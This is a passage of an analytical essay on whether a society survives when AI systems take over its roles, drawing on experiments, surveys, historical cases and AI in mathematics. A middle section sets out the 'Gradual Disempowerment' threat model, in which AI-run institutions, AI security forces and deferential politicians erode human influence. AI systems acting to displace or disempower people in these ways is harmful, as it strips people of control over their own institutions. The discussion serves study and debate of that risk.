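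In networks where the human bias lowered scores, the person directly after the algorithm scored about 31 points more than otherwise expected. The next person gained about 13 points, which could have been due to chance, and later players had no measurable gain. People copied the algorithm's moves less often than human moves that had scored equally well. They didn't know which moves were the algorithm's, so they probably disliked the moves themselves.

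Three years later, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues reported a more lasting effect in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025). They divided 1,155 people into 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines, and every later player was human.

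The task again rewarded patience. A player who always chose the move with the highest immediate gain could earn at most about 2,000 points, from ten gains of 200. The best strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points and then gain 400 points seven times, for a total of 2,650. The machines learned this strategy in less than five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks. Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered it, and four others then learned it from that discovery.

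In the populations that began with machines, people learned the strategy readily. Nine of the 15 populations kept it in every generation, although the machines were present only in the first. The other six learned it and then lost it. Between about 30 and 50 percent of players in each generation wrote that they deliberately accepted losses. The next generation did not receive these notes, so each generation had to work the idea out by watching.

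Several differences between the experiments could explain why the strategy lasted longer in the second. In the 2022 experiment, each player saw only one predecessor, and the researchers had tuned the algorithm to perform about as well as a person. In the later experiment, the machines were clearly better, and players could compare the scores of five possible teachers. About 87 percent chose the highest scorer. By the final generation, every player in the mixed populations had a line of teachers that began with a machine.

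Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that people keep a machine's discovery if it is hard for them to find on their own, possible to learn and visibly better than what they already do. These conditions can be hard to meet together. In pilot experiments, people found the easy strategies without help and could not learn the ones that required long, exact sequences of moves. In *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026), Thomas Eisenmann, one of the study's lead authors, says that discoveries people can understand could help them develop and preserve new skills.

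The study is the closest of these experiments to the handover, but the direction is reversed. The machines did the task once and left, and people did all the work afterwards. In the town, that would be like an AI baker inventing a better loaf, teaching the two human bakers to make it and moving on. The study shows that knowledge from a machine can become part of a human tradition. It doesn't show whether the tradition would survive if machines kept doing the work and no human needed to learn it.

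### Which jobs people would keep from AI

In 2025, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults about which of 940 occupations they would agree to hand over to AI. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, participants rated a sample of occupations twice, first for AI as it was and then for an imagined AI that did the job better than humans for less money. A majority supported automation in 30 percent of occupations in the first case and in 58 percent in the second.

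Friis and Riley also measured whether people found the use of AI in a job inherently wrong. *Drawing the Line* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) describes the seven-item scale, which included an item on whether people would feel betrayed on learning that the job involved AI. An occupation counted as off-limits if its average score was above the neutral midpoint by more than the margin of error. About 12 percent of occupations did, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists. Roughly another 30 percent were not clearly off-limits, but a majority would not support automating them even with a superior AI.

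Each participant rated only ten occupations, so each occupation had about 25 raters, and the overall percentages are more reliable than the result for any single occupation. The off-limits occupations tended to involve caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking or spiritual leadership. These traits do not include power over other people, which is what most worries opponents of control successionism. A job such as mayor might still be off-limits because it involves public speaking.

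Other research also suggests that some objections have little to do with performance. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most participants did not oppose the use of AI, but most of those who did said they would still oppose it even if it proved beneficial. They were predicting their own reactions, and people may be more flexible when the benefit is real and their neighbours have accepted AI.

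Workers accept AI for some tasks within their own jobs but not others. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) found that workers were positive about automating 46.1 percent of the tasks they performed, even after considering job loss and reduced enjoyment. Downes and her colleagues interviewed academics and communications professionals about their use of generative AI. One academic would let it suggest the key points of a lecture but not write the whole lecture, because "That wouldn't be my contribution". She was happy to have some help in her role, but she did not want the title of lecturer while something else performed the role.

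None of these surveys asked whether a society would still be the same one after the change. They also covered jobs or tasks one at a time, and people can approve each step of a change they would reject as a whole. If the town's residents judged its posts as Friis and Riley's participants judged occupations, they would give about 230 of the 400 to a superior AI without being asked whether they wanted to live in a town where AI did that many jobs. The surveys also left out positions that aren't occupations, such as parent, neighbour and friend, which most people hold for longer than any job.

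### What a test of the handover would need

A direct test would have to change who performs a group's roles while keeping both the roles and the members. As part of it, participants could read about the town's four cases and judge whether it is still the same town. Since "same" can also mean merely alike, researchers should also ask about consequences, such as whether a town that borrowed money for a bridge before the handover still owes it afterward. Someone who says yes in case (b) and no in case (d) is treating the residents as the debtor, whatever she says about whether the town is the same.

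The stories should also vary how fast the change happens and whether the residents agreed to it, since Simmel and Truccone-Borgogno thought these mattered. Some participants should read about a chess club and others about a country, to test whether judgments about clubs carry over to larger societies, which existing studies leave open. In another version, 300 residents could move across the river and run their own affairs. This would test whether participants think the original society continues with the working posts, as many did with Drifter, or with the people who left.

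The other part would use real groups. Researchers would recruit teams of six, each with a treasurer, a buyer, a record-keeper and so on, to run a small joint enterprise for several weeks. That would give them time to form habits and perhaps some loyalty. Each team would then go through one of five changes.

| Condition | Who does the work afterwards | What the original members do |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The original members | Carry on |
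| Succession | Human newcomers | Leave one by one |
| Contractors | Human outsiders | Stay, without tasks |
| Handover | AI systems | Stay, without tasks |
| Abolition | Nobody | Stay, without tasks |

If members of the handover teams lose interest in each other, the cause could be the AI or simply having nothing to do. Only a comparison with teams whose work goes to human contractors from outside can show which. Comparing the handover with abolition would show whether it helps that the work continues. Case (d) leaves no members to question, so it can appear only in the stories.

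Before the change, the researchers could plant a harmless custom in each team, as Jacobs and Campbell did, and later check whether the members still follow it and teach it to a newcomer. They could also ask members how strongly they feel they belong to the team and whether they would repay a small debt it took on earlier. At the end, the researchers could withdraw the AI systems without warning and see whether the members can resume the work. Brinkmann and colleagues used fifteen populations in each condition. Using fifteen teams per condition here would require 75 teams and 450 people, plus the newcomers and contractors.

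Different results would favour different versions of the people view. If the members of handover teams kept their custom, paid their debt and still thought of themselves as a team, that would suggest a bond can outlast shared work. If attachment collapsed in both the contractor and handover teams, idleness would be the more likely cause, and supporters of the bond version would have more reason to worry about any arrangement that leaves members without tasks. The simple people view would be unaffected, since it requires only that the members exist.

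No result could by itself settle the question of identity, because a theorist who thinks a group consists of its roles can accept that the members feel like strangers and still say that the group is thriving. The groups would also be tiny and short-lived. Their members could go home each evening to towns where other people ran the shops and courts, and they would know that the experiment would end.

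## Societies in which people and roles came apart

In some societies, people and their roles have been separated for decades or centuries. The Crow, the English after 1066, the citizens of Qatar and the islanders of Vanuatu kept and lost such different things that comparing them is useful, even though historians can't vary one factor at a time as experimenters can.

### The Crow after the buffalo

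The Crow hunted buffalo in what is now the western United States until near the end of the nineteenth century, when outside pressure pushed them onto a reservation. Their last great chief, Plenty Coups, gave a long interview about his life a few years before he died in 1932, according to Critical Muslim's *Last Word Radical Hope*. He said that when the buffalo went away, his people's hearts fell to the ground and they could not lift them up again, and that "after this nothing happened."

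The philosopher Jonathan Lear took that last sentence almost literally in *Radical Hope* (2006). Charles Taylor set out Lear's argument in The New York Review of Books. A Crow warrior who planted his coup stick in front of an enemy drew a line and then had to hold it or die. The Crow's boundaries moved because they followed the herds, and counting coups forced rivals to recognize those boundaries. Once intertribal war ended on the reservation, a man could still push a stick into the ground, but nothing he did with it could count as a coup.

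Lear compared the Crow warrior to a diner in a world that no longer has restaurants, where "ordering" no longer means anything. He distinguished this from the problem of a diner who can't order a buffalo burger because someone has killed the last buffalo.

If the town abolishes its bakery, as in case (c), everyone still knows what a baker is, and someone could reopen it. The Crow, by contrast, lost the circumstances in which a man could be a warrior. A handover to AI takes away less, because the court still hears cases and a resident could in principle serve as a judge. Even so, a resident who held mock trials in an empty courtroom would have something in common with the man and his stick, while one who baked at home would not, because people could still eat the bread.

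War had shaped almost every part of Crow life. Taylor cites the anthropologist Robert Lowie, who visited the Crow about a century before the review. Lowie reported that girls as well as boys were named after famous exploits, that women gained honour from their husbands' deeds, and that war was the main subject of prayer. Taylor contrasts this with a modern violinist whose profession suddenly disappears. The loss would be hard for her, but she could still be a wife, a churchgoer or a political activist. A complete handover to AI would fall between the two, since it would take every occupation at once but leave families, friendships and churches.

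The chief may simply have been describing despair. Lear set that reading aside because he thought it replaced the chief's sense of what is true with our own. But despair is compatible with Lear's reading, since a man can be heartbroken and also right that the old deeds have become impossible. The sentence before the famous passage, quoted on the blog The New Yorker and Me, suggests a plainer reading. Plenty Coups said he could think back and tell much more "of war and horse-stealing". He may have meant that he had no more stories of that kind to tell. This is similar to Lear's view that the Crow had lost the concepts for telling their story, but it claims less.

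A great deal happened afterwards, and Plenty Coups was responsible for much of it. He took guidance from a dream that told the Crow to listen like the chickadee, a bird that in their tradition foretold events and learned by watching others. He led them into settled farming and urged the young to attend universities. In the early twentieth century he took delegations to Washington that kept large territories under Crow control. He said he had allied with the United States against rival tribes because only this "might save our beautiful country for us".

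Lear calls Plenty Coups's attitude radical hope, meaning hope for a good that those hoping for it do not yet have the concepts to understand. Taylor doubts that anyone can sustain such hope without some definite faith, whether in God, history or human resilience. The Sioux leader Sitting Bull made a more basic objection, that cooperating with the government was dishonourable. Lear declined to say which leader was right. Taylor thinks Lear's own evidence favours Plenty Coups, although he admits that the government's broken agreements make the case against cooperation look strong.

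Taylor writes that many Crow people survive and their culture is gone, but he also credits them with inventing a new way of life in "creative continuity" with the old one. The simple people view implies that the society survived. On Tuomela's conditions, its survival depends on whether the Crow accepted farming as a continuation of their old life. The dream gave them a reason to, because it came from their own tradition. On the roles view, the society Plenty Coups was born into ended within his lifetime, and he became a leader of its successor.

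### England under new lords

William, Duke of Normandy, conquered England in 1066. In 1086 his officials compiled Domesday Book, a survey that names almost everyone who held property south of the River Tees, both then and before the conquest. Baxter and Lewis are trying to identify all of these people. Their paper, *Domesday Book and the Transformation of English Landed Society, 1066–1086*, calls the conquest the most comprehensive elite takeover in England's recorded history.

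They use a broad definition of "English" from William's laws, which covers anyone who lived in England under Edward the Confessor, the king who died in January 1066. So they count Osbern fitzOsbern as English, although he was a Norman and a cousin of both Edward and William. Even by this definition, few of the English still held much land in 1086.

| English landholders in 1086 | Number | Net annual value of their land |
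|---|---|---|
| Lay people listed by name as holding directly from the king | 44 | £1,515 |
| Clergy and religious houses holding directly from the king | 15 | £2,335 |
| Minor royal servants and others holding directly from the king | 376 | £886 |
| Tenants of other lords | 1,177 | £1,498 |
| Total | 1,612 | £6,234 |

That total was about 8 percent of all the landed wealth in the survey. The historian Hugh Thomas had earlier estimated about 4 percent. Baxter and Lewis describe their figures as a provisional model, because Domesday Book lists about 29,000 pieces of property under only about 1,800 names, and it is often hard to tell whether two entries for a Godwine refer to the same man. But no plausible correction would change the conclusion that the English elite lost its position.

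Below the landholders, most English people stayed where they were and went on ploughing, milling and herding for different lords. The survey counts 268,984 heads of household, according to Brewminate, and leaves some households out. Baxter and Lewis find 7,335 landholders in 1086. Even if all of them except the 1,612 had been newcomers, the newcomers would have equalled only about 2 percent of the household heads.

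Many institutions continued too. England still had a king, bishops, abbots and sheriffs. The shires and their subdivisions, the hundreds, still had their courts, and the king still collected the old land tax. A few people kept their careers. Osbern was a royal chaplain under Edward, served both Harold and William, and became Bishop of Exeter in 1072. Wulfstan was Bishop of Worcester before the conquest and still held the post in 1086.

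But the new occupants also changed the structure. The king's own estates grew from 12 percent of recorded landed wealth to 21 percent, and by 1086 every landholder held land either directly from him or through another lord. Historians disagree about how far the rest of the structure changed. Some, including Peter Sawyer, have argued that Normans often took over a particular Englishman's estates as a unit, which would mean that the change among landlords was mostly a change of occupants. Robin Fleming and others think that the conquerors broke up many old lordships, in which case many of the landlords' positions would have been new as well.

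People at the time could mourn the elite without thinking that the kingdom had ended. In the 1120s the monk William of Malmesbury, who had one English and one Norman parent, complained that foreigners ruled England and that no Englishman was an earl, a bishop or an abbot. Yet his history of the kings of the English runs from the Saxon invasions through the conquest to his own day, as the story of a single kingdom. Modern historians make a similar distinction. Baxter and Lewis called their research project *Profile of a Doomed Elite*, and historians say that Anglo-Saxon England ended in 1066 but not that England did.

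### Citizens and workers in Qatar

Most of the English kept their work but lost control of their country. In Qatar, foreigners do most of the work, but a Qatari ruling family has kept control. Qataris made up 127,477 of the country's 2,240,506 economically active people in 2024, or about 6 percent, according to the official labour survey figures in GLMM's *Qatar*, a table from a research programme on Gulf migration.

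| Sector | Qataris | Everyone | Qatari share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government departments | 88,722 | 166,013 | 53% |
| Government companies | 15,828 | 80,102 | 20% |
| Mixed public and private | 11,454 | 39,181 | 29% |
| Private companies | 10,223 | 1,775,873 | 0.6% |
| Domestic work | 0 | 169,205 | 0% |

So Qatari citizens have not stopped working altogether. About 70 percent of those who are economically active work in government departments, where they make up slightly more than half of the staff. Citizens also own businesses. A second GLMM table lists 3,177 Qatari employers and 4,384 foreign ones, which makes a Qatari in the workforce about twelve times as likely as a foreigner to be an employer. The survey sampled about 65,000 people, so the small numbers are less certain than the overall pattern.

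Qatar's government wants more citizens in private-sector jobs, and in September 2026 the labour ministry began consulting state-owned companies and other bodies on a plan to achieve this (Gulf Times, *Ministry seeks firms' input on Qatarisation plan*, 2026). In October the ministry reported that 1,880 citizens had found private-sector work (Al-Sharq, *العمل*, 2026). That is about one for every 940 foreigners in the private sector.

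These figures don't measure political control. Qatar is a hereditary monarchy ruled by the Al Thani family, and the emir appoints the ministers. In 2021 citizens elected two-thirds of the Shura Council, which reviews laws, but in November 2024 voters approved a constitutional change that lets the emir appoint all its members. Foreign workers have no vote, and citizens outside the ruling family have little say over who governs, even if they hold government posts.

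Even so, Qataris control the institutions and can decide which foreigners enter the country and on what terms. By Simmel's standard, they can replace the people who do the work. But they could not do all the work themselves, because 127,477 people can't do 2.2 million jobs. A town after a handover could be in the same position if it could switch AI suppliers but had too few trained residents to run the court and the clinic without AI.

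On Ritchie's account, most members of Qatari society are foreigners, because they fill most of its roles. Someone who holds the people view can count the citizens as the society and the foreigners as people it employs. The law treats the foreigners roughly this way, although many have lived in Qatar for decades. This position becomes less comfortable as those who fill the roles gain recognized interests of their own. *Qatar charts new course with 6-year labour strategy* (Adly, 2026) reports that a six-year strategy announced in late 2026 is meant to give nearly 900,000 workers a structured system of workplace representation. It would not give them representation in government.

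Officials discuss the low number of citizens in private companies as an employment problem, not as the end of Qatari society. Mass immigration came with oil and gas wealth in the twentieth century, so the arrangement is much more recent than the changes in England or Vanuatu. Energy revenue has also always funded it, and it is harder to judge whether institutions keep serving people whose work they no longer need when the country can so easily afford to support them.

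### Vanuatu's languages and its people

The first people to settle Vanuatu, an archipelago in the south-west Pacific, arrived about 3,000 years ago. Archaeologists call their culture Lapita and identify it by its decorated pottery. They probably spoke Austronesian languages, a family that spread from Taiwan, and their ancestry was almost entirely East Asian. People in Vanuatu still speak Austronesian languages, but most of their ancestry is now Papuan, from the much older population of New Guinea and nearby islands.

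Two studies reported this change. In *Language continuity despite population replacement in Remote Oceania*, Posth, Naegele and colleagues (2018) analysed DNA from 19 ancient people across the South Pacific and 27 living people from Vanuatu. They described an almost complete replacement of the first settlers' ancestry, and called it extremely rare, perhaps unprecedented, for a language to continue through such a change. In *Population Turnover in Remote Oceania Shortly after Initial Settlement*, Lipson, Skoglund and colleagues (2018) compared 14 ancient people from Vanuatu with 185 living ones. They estimated Papuan ancestry at about 2 percent in the early settlers, about 96 percent in someone who died about 2,300 years ago, and 80 to 90 percent in people on most of the islands today.

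Later work indicates that the replacement was much less complete in some places than in others. Arauna, Bergstedt and colleagues (2022), in *The genomic landscape of contemporary western Remote Oceanians*, studied 1,439 people from 29 islands, whose East Asian-related ancestry ranged from about 15 to 55 percent. Some of it came with Polynesians who arrived within the last thousand years, but Polynesian migration can't explain the whole range. People on the island of Ambae have little Polynesian ancestry but 1.8 times as much East Asian-related ancestry as people on the surrounding islands. The general picture still stands. Liu, Eakin and colleagues (2026), in *Papuan Admixture Predated the Settlement of Palau*, report that most indigenous people in Vanuatu have over 80 percent Papuan ancestry.

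The word "replacement" can also suggest that the first settlers left no descendants. Spriggs, Valentin and colleagues (2019) reject that reading in *Revisiting ancient DNA insights into the human history of the Pacific Islands*, saying that all indigenous Pacific islanders today descend partly from the region's first inhabitants. Critics had doubted that fewer than a dozen ancient samples could support such large conclusions. They replied that one person's genome carries information about thousands of ancestors. That is a good answer about ancestry, but a genome doesn't show who was a chief or who inherited a garden.

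Researchers disagree on how fast the change was. Posth and colleagues describe repeated migrations and gradual mixing, while Spriggs and colleagues favour a fairly distinct second wave. In *Three Phases of Ancient Migration Shaped the Ancestry of Human Populations*, Lipson, Spriggs and colleagues (2020) found that nearly all the Papuan ancestry could have come from a single source, probably the island of New Britain, which fits a distinct wave better. The DNA record is thinnest for the period when the Papuan newcomers arrived. According to *An Ancient DNA Pacific Journey*, Lipson's first study had no usable samples from that period, between about 2,900 and 2,300 years ago.

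Arauna and her colleagues estimate that about 94 percent of the male ancestors of today's population were Papuan-related, but only about 66 percent of the female ancestors were. This difference may help explain how the languages lasted. If many newcomers were men who had children with local women, the children could have learned their mothers' languages. This is a guess, because DNA can't show which languages people spoke. A similar pattern appeared much later, when Polynesians settled in parts of Vanuatu and had children with people who often kept their own languages.

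The people of Palau, farther north-west, also speak an Austronesian language, but Liu and colleagues found that their ancestry has stayed at about 60 percent East Asian and 40 percent Papuan for some 2,800 years. A linguist could not tell from the languages alone that Vanuatu's population had changed and Palau's had not.

Vanuatu is the weakest of the four cases for the question about roles. A language is part of a culture but isn't a role, and there are no records of the islands' offices from that period. The newcomers also became parents and neighbours, so the change was closer to case (a), in which new members take over from old ones, than to case (d), in which no people remain. Vanuatu does show that one important part of a culture can pass to a population with mostly different ancestors.

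### What people count as an end

The last column of the table gives the outcome that the other columns might predict.

| Society | People | Roles | Performers | Who controls the institutions | Do people speak of an end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Crow | Many survived | Warrior and hunter lost their point; farming replaced them | Nobody in the old roles | The US government, though the Crow kept much land | Yes, of a culture and a way of life |
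| England, 1066–1086 | Most stayed | Most offices continued; landholding changed | Newcomers in high posts, the English in the fields | William and his followers | Of an elite and a period, but not of the kingdom |
| Qatar | Citizens remain | Continue, with many new jobs | Mostly foreigners | The ruling family | Not in official plans, which treat it as an employment problem |
| Vanuatu | Most ancestry changed, unevenly | Unknown, but the languages continued | Newcomers and people of mixed descent | Unknown | Of a population, but not of its languages |

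Whether a people survives is a poor predictor of whether its civilization does. The Crow survived, yet Plenty Coups described an end more starkly than anyone else in the table. Who performs the roles is no better a predictor. Foreigners make up 94 percent of Qatar's workforce, while in England most of the people who did the daily work stayed the same.

Loss of control better explains whether people say that something has ended. The Crow and the English both lost control, and in both cases people speak of something ending. Qatar's rulers kept it, and official plans there don't describe the society as ending. But control can't explain why people say that a whole way of life ended for the Crow, and only an elite and a period ended in England. In these cases, how much people say has ended goes with what happened to the roles. The English still had bishops, sheriffs and ploughmen after 1066, while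 on the reservation nobody could be a warrior in the old sense.

The evidence for this pattern is weak, since Vanuatu has no entry for control and the other three cases differ in dozens of other ways. The cases were also chosen for contrast, and a random sample of conquests and migrations might show something else. A better test would need a people who freely gave up their central roles but kept control of their affairs. If they said that their society had ended, the loss of roles would be the more likely cause.

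If the pattern did hold for AI, the handover in case (b) could resemble either Qatar or England. If residents kept authority over the systems, they would be like the Qatari rulers, with others doing nearly all the work. If authority passed to the systems or their suppliers, historians might say, as they do of England, that the same civilization had continued under new rulers, though this would hardly reassure anyone who mainly worried about losing power.

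Judgments about whether a civilization survived also depend heavily on who describes what happened. Plenty Coups gave his own account, but the English ploughmen of 1086 left none. William had a strong reason to emphasize continuity, because he claimed to be Edward's lawful heir. Domesday Book calls the old order the time of King Edward and generally gives Harold, the king William defeated, only his earlier title of earl. Whoever kept the records after a handover to AI might have a similar reason to describe it as a lawful succession.

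The newcomers in all these societies were human, so they could marry into the existing population. The Normans who took over offices from the English after the conquest married into English families, and within about a century their descendants were English themselves. In the late 1170s the royal treasurer, Richard fitzNigel, wrote that among free people it was hardly possible to tell who was English and who was Norman by descent. In Vanuatu the mixing went further, and people there now descend from both the first settlers and the Papuan newcomers.

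AI systems can't marry into a society, so its residents would have to either decide to admit them as members or live alongside them as outsiders. Qatari citizens live this way with foreign workers, who do most of the country's work but are not citizens.

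## What happens to people whose functions AI takes over

In case (b), the residents live on while AI systems do the work of all 400 posts. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues gave a six-step argument for doubting that the residents would live well or survive for long. They argued that institutions have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation, and that AI removes this need.

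1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want at present, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep them that way in two ways. They do it deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and they do it without trying, because these systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI systems replace that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
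4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, since money can buy political influence and politics can shape markets.
6. If all the systems drift away from people's interests, people may lose the power to command resources or affect what happens, and in the end perhaps even the means to feed themselves.

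The influence people have without trying is easy to overlook, because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it. Wages and other pay for labour have made up about 60 percent of US national income for over a century. A customer can buy a coffee because growers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and she can pay for it mainly because someone pays her to work.

States depend on people in a similar way. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has a reason to educate them and keep their goodwill. Human police officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, but an AI police force might never refuse. A government funded by taxes on AI firms also has less to lose when citizens are unhappy, which Kulveit and colleagues say is true of states funded by oil. Harmful ideologies have needed human followers too, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out with them.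 Such an ideology might survive if AI systems could spread it.

In the town, the mayor has always had to keep the bakers, teachers and constables reasonably content. Once AI takes over their jobs, she can ignore the residents and still have bread and patrolled streets. Kulveit and colleagues think the obvious remedy, taxing what the AI systems produce and sharing it out, only moves the problem, because people who live on payments from the state depend on it and have lost their leverage over it.

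"Gradual Disempowerment" describes two possible outcomes. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In the more severe one, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

History fits the argument only loosely. Plantation owners depended completely on the people they enslaved but did not serve those people's interests, so being needed is not enough to protect anyone. People are also sometimes cared for without being needed. The town's clinic treats pensioners and people too ill to work, who will never repay it. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the pensioners have working children who vote, and that nobody knows how long such care would last in a town with no workers. Norway is harder for them to answer, because it was already a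 democracy when it found oil in the North Sea in 1969 and has remained one. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so their example doesn't show whether a democracy could survive the end of human work.

### Why the members may need some of their roles

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is compatible with the people view, because it concerns what keeps the residents safe, whatever the town consists of. Someone who holds the people view can think that roles are no part of what a society is and still want its members to keep some of them, just as a woman may need her salary even though it is no part of her. If absolute disempowerment is a real danger, case (b) could be an early stage of case (d).

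Some roles would protect residents much more than others if people kept them. A night porter has little power over anyone, but a constable can refuse an order, an auditor can find out where money went, and an engineer can shut down the waterworks. A town with 400 posts might safely hand 380 of them to AI if it chose carefully which 20 to keep for people.

Keeping those 20 in name only would not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues expect that politicians may still officially make decisions while asking AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and even what the current law is. Such politicians would hold their roles without performing them and would have little power to refuse anything.

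### Whether people would put up with it

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) examines the argument of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He finds that in both, each loss of control makes the next more likely, and nothing counteracts this. He objects that the people in these scenarios hardly react to what is happening to them, which he thinks treats society as a passive recipient of technology.

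Jedlička points out that disruptive technologies have repeatedly met organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers later attacked threshing machines. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. He adds that many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the textile workers did. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union has strong protections for workers and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies. He therefore thinks a permanent, worldwide loss of influence is unlikely.

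He himself proposes that the expectation of very powerful AI could transform society before the technology arrives. He calls this a social singularity. If enough people believed the forecast of gradual disempowerment and acted on it, they could prevent it from coming true.

Kulveit and colleagues asked whether people would notice and stop the process. They answered that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that AI-assisted security forces might head off protests. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, adds that people need expertise, standing, and working institutions to challenge an AI system's decisions, and that all three decay with disuse. For example, an agency may keep moving the analysts who could have foreseen a slow-developing problem onto the latest emergency, until none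 of them does that work any more.

In Sahoo's simulation of this decline, people's capacity to govern fell past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with the usual safeguards, such as procedures for contesting decisions. Sahoo chose the model's equations and did not fit them to any real government, so the simulation illustrates the argument but does not test it.

The best reply to Jedlička, I think, combines Sahoo's point with one about bargaining power.

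A strike hurts an employer who needs the strikers. In 2023, striking Hollywood writers could stop studios from making new shows, but the same strike would do little harm to a studio that no longer employed writers. Refusing to work, pay or obey orders becomes less effective as AI takes over people's roles, so people would be less able to resist just as they had more reason to.

Jedlička can still reasonably answer that people can resist early. Their success would depend largely on whether they become alarmed while they still have bargaining power, and rising incomes could delay that alarm. Jedlička acknowledges that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest breaks out. He also warns that societies that escaped earlier technological traps may have been lucky.

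### Mathematics in autumn 2026

Nobody has observed a whole society handing its roles to AI. Sienicki and Sienicki divide permanent disempowerment into three changes, and hold that each needs its own evidence: authority passes to AI systems, people lose practical influence, and they lose any realistic way of getting it back. Researchers have so far studied only parts of societies, over weeks or months. Of these parts, research mathematics has changed most visibly.

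In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. They took about six weeks. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the proof consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The computer confirmed the logic before any human had worked out the ideas behind it. At almost the same time, an Italian who had worked on the problem independently for nearly 12 years rushed out his unfinished manuscript.

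That month Anthropic and OpenAI also published separate proofs of a 1979 conjecture by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. The conjecture implies that there is no fast general method for computing the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that the two announcements came a few hours apart.

Two months earlier, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other Fields medallists had protested against AI companies' use of famous problems as a benchmark. They wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. When only people could solve a famous problem, a solution was a sign that somebody had a new idea. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying it, until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that a rush of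 AI-generated solutions would stop people from passing on ideas in this way.

Their complaint closely resembles the argument of Kulveit and colleagues. Mathematicians gained understanding as a by-product of having to find proofs themselves, much as citizens gained schools because states needed educated workers. The medallists likewise called their community a miniature version of humanity in many ways, and warned that everyone might lose sight of what work was meant to achieve.

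Other mathematicians have replied that understanding can survive the change. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind pointed out that some human proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which covers thousands of pages, already exceed what any one mathematician can absorb. He thinks a "village of mathematicians" could interpret an AI system's proofs in the same way. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argued that mathematicians should preserve people's ability to understand and explore the subject, but not preserve unsolved problems merely to protect a familiar way of working.

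### What young mathematicians expect

A community also needs new members. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) collected anonymous answers from 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at almost 60 institutions. Nearly 70 percent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. According to DeepTech, more than three-quarters said the speed of AI was reducing their motivation.

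The question behind the first result was about the "probability of you continuing in academic math", as quoted in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026). DeepTech described the result as a decline in willingness to stay, but someone who loves the subject as much as ever could report a lower probability because she expects fewer jobs. The difference between willingness and probability matters for the bond version of the people view, which holds that a group depends on its members' commitment, not on their job prospects.

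More than half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it, but over 60 percent paid for a subscription themselves. About 17 percent of all respondents spent $200 a month on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. DeepTech attributes this mostly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. Kulveit and colleagues predicted this kind of pressure to adopt AI because competitors do, and also that people would stop investing in skills they expected AI to take over, even before it did.

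The survey can't show how many people will leave. It began as a questionnaire for one department and spread from there, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. It recorded expectations at one moment, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, with no comparable survey from earlier years. It also can't separate the effect of AI from the usual anxieties of people in insecure jobs.

### Whether an AI system can be an author

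Mathematicians also disagree about who should get credit when an AI system finds a proof. In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* reported three practices. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorses and thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves authorship for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic has listed Claude as an author. By then, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI.

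If an author is whoever produced the proof, Claude has a good claim to authorship. But an author also has duties, such as crediting earlier work, correcting mistakes and answering questions. Claude can answer questions about a proof, and may do it better than the person who typed the request. It is less clear who must act if the paper used somebody's idea without credit. A company can apologise and publish a correction, which is an argument for OpenAI's practice, but a company is not a good source of answers about the mathematics.

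Authorship also affects who becomes a professional mathematician, because universities hire people largely for their papers. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) note that AI models can now produce a decent result within an hour with little or no human help. They expect the profession to move away from an "ownership culture" of priority and publication records, and they want universities to rely more on talks, discussions and oral examinations, which would make authorship matter less, whoever received it.

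### Does the community last if machines find the proofs?

On the roles view, what happens to people depends on which function defines their community. If a mathematical community exists to produce proofs, AI systems can take over its roles and the mathematicians become spectators. If it exists to produce human understanding, people remain indispensable in at least one respect, because an AI system can explain a theorem to a student but can't understand it for her.

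At least some mathematicians saw understanding as the purpose of their work long before machines began to prove theorems ahead of them. Collas (2026) quotes the mathematician William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that "what we are producing is human understanding". The view therefore did not begin as a response to AI, even though universities have long rewarded people for being first and the Fields Medal often goes to people who solved famous problems.

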